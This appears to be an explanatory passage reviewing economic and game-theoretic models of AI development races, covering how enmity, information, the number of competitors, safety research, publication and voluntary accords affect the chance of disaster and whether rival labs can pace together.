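Teams are safer when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because each then behaves like an average competitor with a fair chance of winning, and so has something to lose. A team that learns it is weak no longer has much to lose, while one that learns its rival is close sees that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

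When capability matters a lot (*μ* = 4), private knowledge is much safer than public knowledge, because a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, whereas public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. At low enmity, public knowledge can be the safer of the two. The 18% in the fourth row is surprisingly high for teams that think a disaster ten times as bad as defeat. A very weak team has almost no chance of winning, so it loses almost nothing by cutting safety, even if winning would bring only a small gain. A slightly stronger team then cuts safety a little to stay ahead of it, and this leads still stronger teams to cut too.

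Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, adding competitors raises the risk if *μ* is low but can reduce it if *μ* is high. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because five teams are seldom all weak. Armstrong and colleagues still thought it was usually better to encourage teams to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation also favors speed.

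### When a small lead does not settle the race

All these figures assume that the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore generalized the model for two states, so that a state ahead by *d* in capability minus safety wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version.

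As in Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals have less reason to hurry when luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know no one's capability or only their own, the risk rises with *m* unless it is zero. In their simulations with public information, the risk rises sharply at first, then declines slightly once *m* passes about 20. States that know no one's capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

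Whether public or private information is safer now depends on *m*. With *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Under public information, the danger comes mainly from states that know they are nearly level. Once luck matters, a small cut in safety no longer decides their contest, so they quickly become more careful. Under private information, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and these states respond to luck more slowly.

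The added risk from openness also varies a lot. With those same values and no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% under either kind of information. With *μ* = 4, the risk is 8% when information is private and 21% when it is public.

The atomic bomb project illustrates how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take, and funding rose sharply. The United States went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had by then made this look improbable. Emery-Xu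 and colleagues interpret this history as a case of growing certainty leading a state to favor speed over safety, although a long war against Germany would have had the same effect.

They also use Cold War cases to illustrate the effect of information. The United States put a low priority on launching a satellite quickly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and its first attempt failed in December before a second succeeded in January. This fits the prediction that public knowledge of a close rival is dangerous.

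The missile race of the same years is a less convincing example. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this. But most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

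In both versions of the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a state may run dangerous tests before it loses. Both sides then become more careless, because a state's own precautions protect it less when it wins and partly benefit its rival when it loses. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5% with no information, no luck, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5.

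### A follower with little to lose by gambling

States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy what they have. A state with a little knowledge can deploy only a basic version, at a high risk of disaster, *H*. A state one step further can deploy the basic version at a lower risk, *L*, or an advanced version at risk *H*. A state that has mastered the technology can win without risking disaster. Victory is worth 0, defeat −*e* and disaster −1, with *e* below 1, so disaster is worse than defeat.

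Let *p* be the chance that one deployment of the basic version ends the race, whether in victory or in disaster. If two level states both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2. Deploying the basic version now is better if *pe*/2 is greater than *L*. If knowledge grows slowly, a follower that waits will almost certainly lose, so its expected loss from waiting is close to *e*. It will then deploy the basic version roughly when *pe* is greater than *H*.

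Suppose *L* is 1%, *H* is 11% and *p* is 14%. (In this example, the advanced version has a 25% chance of ending the race each time a state tries it, and a state has a 1% chance of gaining a step of knowledge in each period.) At *e* = 0.5, *pe* is 7%, so the follower waits. At *e* = 0.9, it is 12.6%, so the follower gambles, and keeps gambling after each harmless failure. With these numbers, the model gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

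| Enmity | States level | One state a step behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 41% |

At high enmity, the race would become much safer if the follower caught up, because it could then deploy the same basic version at a risk of 1% instead of 11%. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is one who is behind but could still win by cheating. Runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose, and those far behind give up. A follower's gamble can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a laboratory race also turned to riskier choices.

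The follower's ability matters as much as its hostility. If *p* were 12% instead of 14%, *pe* would be only 10.8% at *e* = 0.9, and the follower would wait. A weak follower that improves may therefore become more dangerous at first, then less dangerous once it draws level. Outside powers worried about a reckless follower might reduce the danger either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues would prefer that outside powers try to reduce enmity or dissuade both sides from deploying.

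### Safer technology, bolder use

Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model. Once the risk falls, a state that has been holding back its most powerful version may deploy it, which increases the pressure on its rival. This is an example of what economists call risk compensation, the tendency to behave less cautiously when an activity becomes safer.

In one example, *e* is 0.3 and *L* is 5%. Each state has a 25% chance of gaining a step of knowledge per period, and the race begins with one state a step behind. The basic version ends the race half the time, and the advanced version does so 95% of the time. The states change their behavior when *H* falls to about 20%, and again when it falls to about 17%. The table gives the risk over the whole race when the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

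| Risk *H* per deployment | What the states do | Risk over the whole race |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the basic version if the follower catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the basic version while the follower waits; both deploy the advanced version if the follower catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 17% |
| Just over 5% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 5% |

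Cutting *H* from 22% to 16% thus quadruples the overall danger. It also lowers both states' expected payoffs, the leader's from about −0.10 to −0.18 and the follower's from −0.27 to −0.41. Even at an *H* of just over 5%, the race is slightly more dangerous than at 22%, when both states were too frightened to deploy.

This effect occurs only if states are holding back their most powerful versions. When enmity is high, they may already be deploying them, and making those versions safer then reduces the overall risk. So safety research is most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes withhold small improvements until they add up to a large one, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had refrained from deploying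 for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while they were still dangerous.

This is a weak argument against safety research in general. The example improves only the riskiest version and leaves the basic one unchanged. It also leaves out every benefit of deployment except victory, whereas releasing a civilian AI system sooner may cure diseases or raise incomes.

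### Where the models agree and where they differ

In all three models, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whether or not the states know each other's capabilities, and whether they choose once or can wait. Enmity here depends on what the winner could do with the technology as well as on bad feeling, so it is low when the prize is small, even between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a next-generation fighter jet, which would hardly be worth a disaster to either side. Better relations between rivals would therefore reduce the danger, and so would limits on what a winner could do with the technology.

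In these models, whether secrecy helps depends on the conditions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more of what they know about their capabilities when enmity and *μ* are low, and keep it secret when either is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues would favor openness while progress is uncertain and secrecy once small leads decide the outcome. Neither model lets rivals reward each other's restraint over time. Fudenberg and Koh's model does, and in it hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

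The disagreement about close races comes from different assumptions about what a follower gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a more capable follower is only a greater threat, and two equally capable teams abandon every precaution when their capabilities are public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up also learns to deploy a given version of the technology more safely. That may be realistic for a follower that does its own research, but one that steals a finished system could catch up without learning how to control it. It would then put more pressure on the leader while remaining just as dangerous itself.

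## How much does competition speed up development, and does the number of firms matter?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a team down but use no resources. In real firms, safety work takes staff and chips that could have gone into faster development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the probability of a disaster.

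### One pool of resources, more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

This can happen because a firm with more rivals can gain proportionally more from extra speed. Suppose each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals can't improve its chance by going faster. With one equal rival, a 1% increase in speed raises its chance from 50% to 50.25%, a relative gain of 0.5%. With nine equal rivals, the same increase raises its chance from 10% to 10.09%, a relative gain of 0.9%. If a cut in safety adds danger only to the races a firm would have won anyway, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm with many rivals gains more from the cut, relative to that danger, than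 a firm with one rival.

As the number of firms and the risk grow, building AGI can have a negative expected payoff even for the firm that builds it. Suppose the first AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 30, while a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others. The firm that builds it then expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody build it. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue expects −0.3 × 30 = −9. If it stays in as one of ten equal competitors, it also has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects −9 + 0.7 = −8.3, which is slightly better, provided that its own efforts add little to the danger.

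Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms at which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. Above that number, firms still race. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, they suggest that this helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them to race. A simpler explanation is that a leader may think disaster is unlikely, or may trust their own company to be more careful than the others. The model can't be used to determine which explanation is true of any real firm.

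The effect of giving every firm more resources also depends on the critical number. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk when it arrives falls if there are few firms and rises if there are many. This is probably because firms benefit from delay only when there are many of them. With few firms, AGI is a good bet, and they race partly to get it earlier. Extra speed saves less time when the race is already fast, so they can put more of the added resources into safety. With many firms, AGI is a bad bet, and each has a reason to go slowly because delay postpones a likely loss. That reason weakens when rivals become faster, because one firm's restraint then delays AGI less. Restricting chips could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments might instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

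### What a month of delay is worth

Measuring how much competition speeds up development requires a benchmark. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares a race between labs with a benchmark in which a common rule sets one pace for all of them, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If no disaster occurs, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as each business. Arriving early improves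 a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. These figures, like many of the other inputs, are judgments rather than measurements.

In the model, slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the labs for longer to the systems they already have. The *value of a month* is the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If total hazard is *H*, the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. At full speed, the value of a month is 0.083. If all three labs took one month longer, the probability of disaster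 would fall from 75% to about 73%.

A lab has less to gain from slowing down by a month on its own. Its delay removes only a third of that hazard, which raises its expected payoff by about 2.75%. But its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers that payoff by about 2.5%, and receiving its money later lowers it by another 0.25%. These effects cancel out, so the lab stays at full speed.

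Gan calls the value at which a lab would just accept another month of delay its hurdle. For a racing lab, the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is only *r*, because when all the labs slow down together, none loses ground and the industry gets the whole benefit. The labs would then keep slowing down until another month was worth just 0.25%.

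### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

A racing lab departs from the common rule for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which is an externality, and the labs compete for the prize. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of these effects.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
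|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each lab counts a third of its hazard, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the externality (the hazard that labs add but don't count) amplify each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average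 share is 44%, so the externality matters more than the contest.

These percentages depend heavily on how Gan sets up the race. No data show how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then picks the *κ* that makes this their best choice. The prize therefore accounts for whatever speed the other motives in the model can't explain. If real labs hurry because they fear a foreign government, need revenue or think the danger is small, this method would attribute their haste to the prize.

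The labs in the model also accept the scenario's estimate of the danger. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality can explain the race without a contest, because they are enough to push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the answers would probably be higher. Still, labs whose leaders share the researchers' view might race even if they gained nothing by coming first.

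The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50% a stable choice. The model spreads the same 75% risk over less time, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and labs have more reason to hurry through it. If *κ* stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put everything except their 5% for safety into capability research. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months.

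The common rule in the table nearly halts capability research. Development is still completed in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold in that time. Investors might not pay for such growth if the systems barely improved. If a common rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the best one would devote 7.7% of computing power to capability research and leave a 47% chance of disaster.

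Even a small first-mover advantage can make firms release much earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary paper, models two firms deciding when to release a system whose quality improves with time. Suppose the first to release gets 60% of the market and the other gets 40%, quality closes about 63% of the gap to its maximum each year, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Under Qi's formulas, a firm with no rival would release after 29 months, at 91% of maximum quality. With a rival, the first release would come in under nine months, at 51%. A monopolist would still release too early for the public good, because in this model society bears the harm from a flawed system and the firm ignores it.

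### Does another competitor make the race worse?

In Gan's baseline model, each additional lab raises the hurdle for all labs, because each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it adds and has one more rival to take the prize from.

| Racing labs | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
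| 4 | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 81% |

Each new lab here brings its own computing power, whereas in the experiment by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms divide a fixed pool. The baseline also assumes that, at any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or four. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then declines, because each lab's chance of winning the prize shrinks as more labs compete. The total risk still rises up to five labs, the most that Gan tests, because something can go wrong at any of them.

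*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different kind of race, in which two rivals are the worst case. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser limits make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Since the loosest limits determine the danger, a player that is stricter than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer. All the players therefore settle on the same limits, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

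Suppose the loss from a disaster is ten times the gain from winning, risk rises in proportion to power, and a player's odds of winning depend on the cube of its power. The lowest risk at which no player wants to loosen its limits is then 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 3.4% with ten. (Polborn's formula gives 2.6% for ten, but it accounts only for small changes, and at that level a player would gain by doubling its power.) Everyone being as reckless as possible is also an equilibrium, whatever the number of players, so having more players allows more caution but does not ensure it.

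The opposite results come mainly from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Polborn's model, a player that takes an extra risk endangers itself whether or not it would have won. That danger stays about the same as more players join, while a small increase in power does less to improve the player's odds of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a player in a large field, which is unlikely to win, will probably never suffer from its own carelessness. The more plausible it is that a losing lab's system could escape control, then, the weaker the case that extra rivals make each lab more reckless. Extra rivals would still add places where an accident could happen, but Polborn's model leaves out this danger because only the loosest limits matter in it.

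In Polborn's and Gan's models, the value of a lead can matter more than the number of rivals. If the odds in Polborn's example depend on the thirtieth power of strength instead of the cube, the risk is 42% with two players and still 34% with ten. In Gan's model, halving *κ* for three labs cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab would.

### If every lab published its findings

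Open publication could in theory slow the race as much as a common rule. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes each capability finding at once, so all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Publication also removes the externality. A lab that does more research brings completion forward slightly for everyone and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion, so for each month it gains, it faces all of the added hazard instead of a third. The labs therefore choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, even though nobody enforces it.

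Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that published its findings three months late would keep a three-month head start, which at Gan's value of *κ* would improve its odds against each rival by about a quarter. Labs could also hold back their best results, and foreign competitors could use whatever the labs released. The only hazard in the model is loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that criminals or hostile governments would misuse the published methods, which is a common reason for keeping them secret.

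### One careful lab, or a voluntary accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause developing or releasing new models if its safety measures fell behind. Qi reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept going.

Gan's results support a weaker version of that claim. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, because each has only one serious rival left. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. However, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. If one lab instead cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

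If one lab slows down, its rivals may not follow. In Gan's model, a slight slowdown by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two, so rivals don't react. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more optimistic model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Much depends on whether rivals believe the commitment, and Anthropic's reversal gives them a reason to doubt it.

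Later in 2026 several companies made a joint commitment, but it doesn't concern speed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, each company promises four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
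- an internal team that checks these controls and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the companies' audits could differ in rigor.

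The accord doesn't change the racing hurdle in Gan's model because every lab can still choose its own pace. It could still reduce the danger if audits led labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. That 21-point drop is larger than the effect of one lab's near-halt. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%. If the audits made safety research more productive instead, labs would speed up, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. This is a milder form of the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. However, the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, so these figures only illustrate what an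 increase could do.

IANS reports that Trump also said at the signing that in this contest "you're probably not going to have a second place". Such beliefs can undo some of the benefit of audits. In Gan's model, if a head start counts for twice as much, the three labs race at the maximum pace and the chance of disaster rises to 81%.

### What a slower race would cost

A takeoff of 69 months instead of 18 would delay the benefits of the most capable systems by more than four years. Gan's common rule doesn't account for how this delay would harm the public. It maximizes only what the labs themselves have at stake, leaving out both their income from customers during the takeoff and any benefit to those customers. Under the rule, labs would have far more computing power left to serve customers, but the AI systems they offered would be weaker. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it can't show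 whether customers would gain or lose. It also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone outside the labs, and including that harm would favor an even slower takeoff.

Dziuda acknowledged to the Harris School of Public Policy that competition normally lowers prices and spurs innovation. An agreement to slow research could also give firms a chance to fix prices or output. Gan thinks regulators can treat limits on the pace of research separately from such collusion, but doesn't argue that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Mergers raise a similar problem. In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, but the model leaves out any harm from the higher prices it could charge or the power it would hold.

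## Can rivals slow down together without an enforcer?

An authority would have to impose the common rule in Gan's calibration on every lab. Without one, rivals will slow down together only if each expects to lose by speeding up. In repeated games, that expectation usually comes from the threat of retaliation, which would leave a rival that cheats worse off later despite its immediate gain.

The threat of retaliation is weaker when a disaster could end the game. In the first example of two firms, a firm that speeds up alone gets 4 in that round instead of 0. If its rival responds by speeding up permanently, each firm gets −2 in every later round. If the game has a probability *q* of continuing after each round, the first firm's expected later losses are 2*q*/(1 − *q*), which exceed its gain of 4 only when *q* is above two thirds. If a catastrophe had a 40% chance of ending the game each round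 whatever the firms did, *q* would be at most 0.6, and the threat of retaliation would not deter either firm.

But in an AI race, the firms' own speed affects the danger. A firm that cheats puts its own future profits at risk, which gives it a reason not to cheat. But a firm that retaliates by racing also adds to the danger, so its threat to retaliate may not be believable. RAND's repeated game can't show which effect matters more, because it fixes the chance of AGI in each round. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger depend on how far development has gotten ahead of safety.

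### A safety threshold that moves

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. This risk may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. If the leader pauses, its existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

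A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. Per unit of current profit, the two obvious courses are worth:

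Pacing together at speed *g*: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Racing together: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard has the same effect as extra impatience because profits could end at any moment. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, while racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, if *λ* is 0.9. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

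### When pacing can hold

The main theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, not on how they got there. It compares two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms always race. In the other, firms that are level at the threshold move with it at speed *g*, a trailing firm races to catch up, and a leading firm does whatever is best for itself, given that its rival is catching up.

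| Effective hazard | In the example | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that the firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race, which is the deadlock described earlier. For example, at a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing is worth 0.40. The public might still want the firms to slow down, because in this model the firms lose only their profits in a disaster.

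The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By racing too, the leader adds (1 − *g*)*α* to the growth of its profits. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader would do better to pace alone for a while, so a race in which nobody ever slows down can't be an equilibrium. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so the range in which the outcome depends on expectations exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other.

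At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in that middle range. If each had to choose one speed, *g* or 1, and keep it forever, they would face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Payoff per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Race while the rival paces (T) | 0.417 |
| Both pace (R) | 0.400 |
| Both race (P) | 0.345 |
| Pace while the rival races (S) | 0.256 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can escape this dilemma because each sees the other's speed and can match it immediately. A firm that speeds up therefore gains no lead and ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.400.

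Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms remember the past and use a grim trigger, as in RAND's repeated game. The threat of a permanent race is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Under this condition, they show that permanent pacing from a level start is possible exactly when both firms value it at least as much as a permanent race. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions. So in the middle range, firms would retaliate despite the danger, and the threat of retaliation can support pacing.

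Memory can also support cooperation that is less safe. If *α* is greater than *r* + *λ*, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. They cooperate by waiting for their turns, but they do so above the safety threshold.

Faster safety progress favors pacing because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.1 and 0.2. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology can lead states to take bolder risks. However, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then pull away from the threshold so slowly that they don't face serious danger for a long time.

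### Why slowing down alone may fail

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a firm in the racing equilibrium can't bring about the pacing one by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is exactly at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader slows to the pace of safety, and the rival, still racing, draws level after 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down.

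If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to follow. This threshold is low because the leader loses little by giving up a small lead.

With these numbers and a constant hazard, however, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better to keep racing, even if it is certain that the rival would pace after catching up. Such a leader earns at least 2.4 times as much as its rival, and in this equilibrium it would have to give up that advantage. If the follower holds back, it takes longer to catch up, which makes waiting less attractive to the leader. A leader may therefore refuse to slow down first even though it believes in the danger and trusts its rival.

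The model omits some of what a company can gain by showing restraint. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that good practices spread because rivals want to recruit the same people. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well.

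### Models that rivals cannot see

To match a rival's speed, a firm must be able to observe it. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, rivals see only deployed systems, and profits and danger come only from those systems.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its faster progress begins to show after *L*. For another *L*, the new models it deploys compete with those of a rival that was still pacing when it developed them. After that, both firms' deployed models advance at full speed, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Counting from the moment the first faster models appear, cheating is worth

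*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*)*s*) d*s* + exp(*β*(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_L^∞ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*)*s*) d*s*

when the hazard is constant. The first integral covers the period in which the rival's deployed models are still advancing at the slow pace, and the second covers the race that follows. With the numbers above and *λ* = 0.9, this simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4*L*).

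With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, as before. Its value rises to 0.40, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. Pacing can last if the lag is shorter than that, but not if it is longer. The same calculation at other hazards gives the following limits.

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Never holds |
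| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | 0.400 | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when firms are moderately afraid. At a hazard of 0.6, they prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, but even a short lag before a rival finds out makes cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wouldn't want to race ahead even if its rival never found out. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

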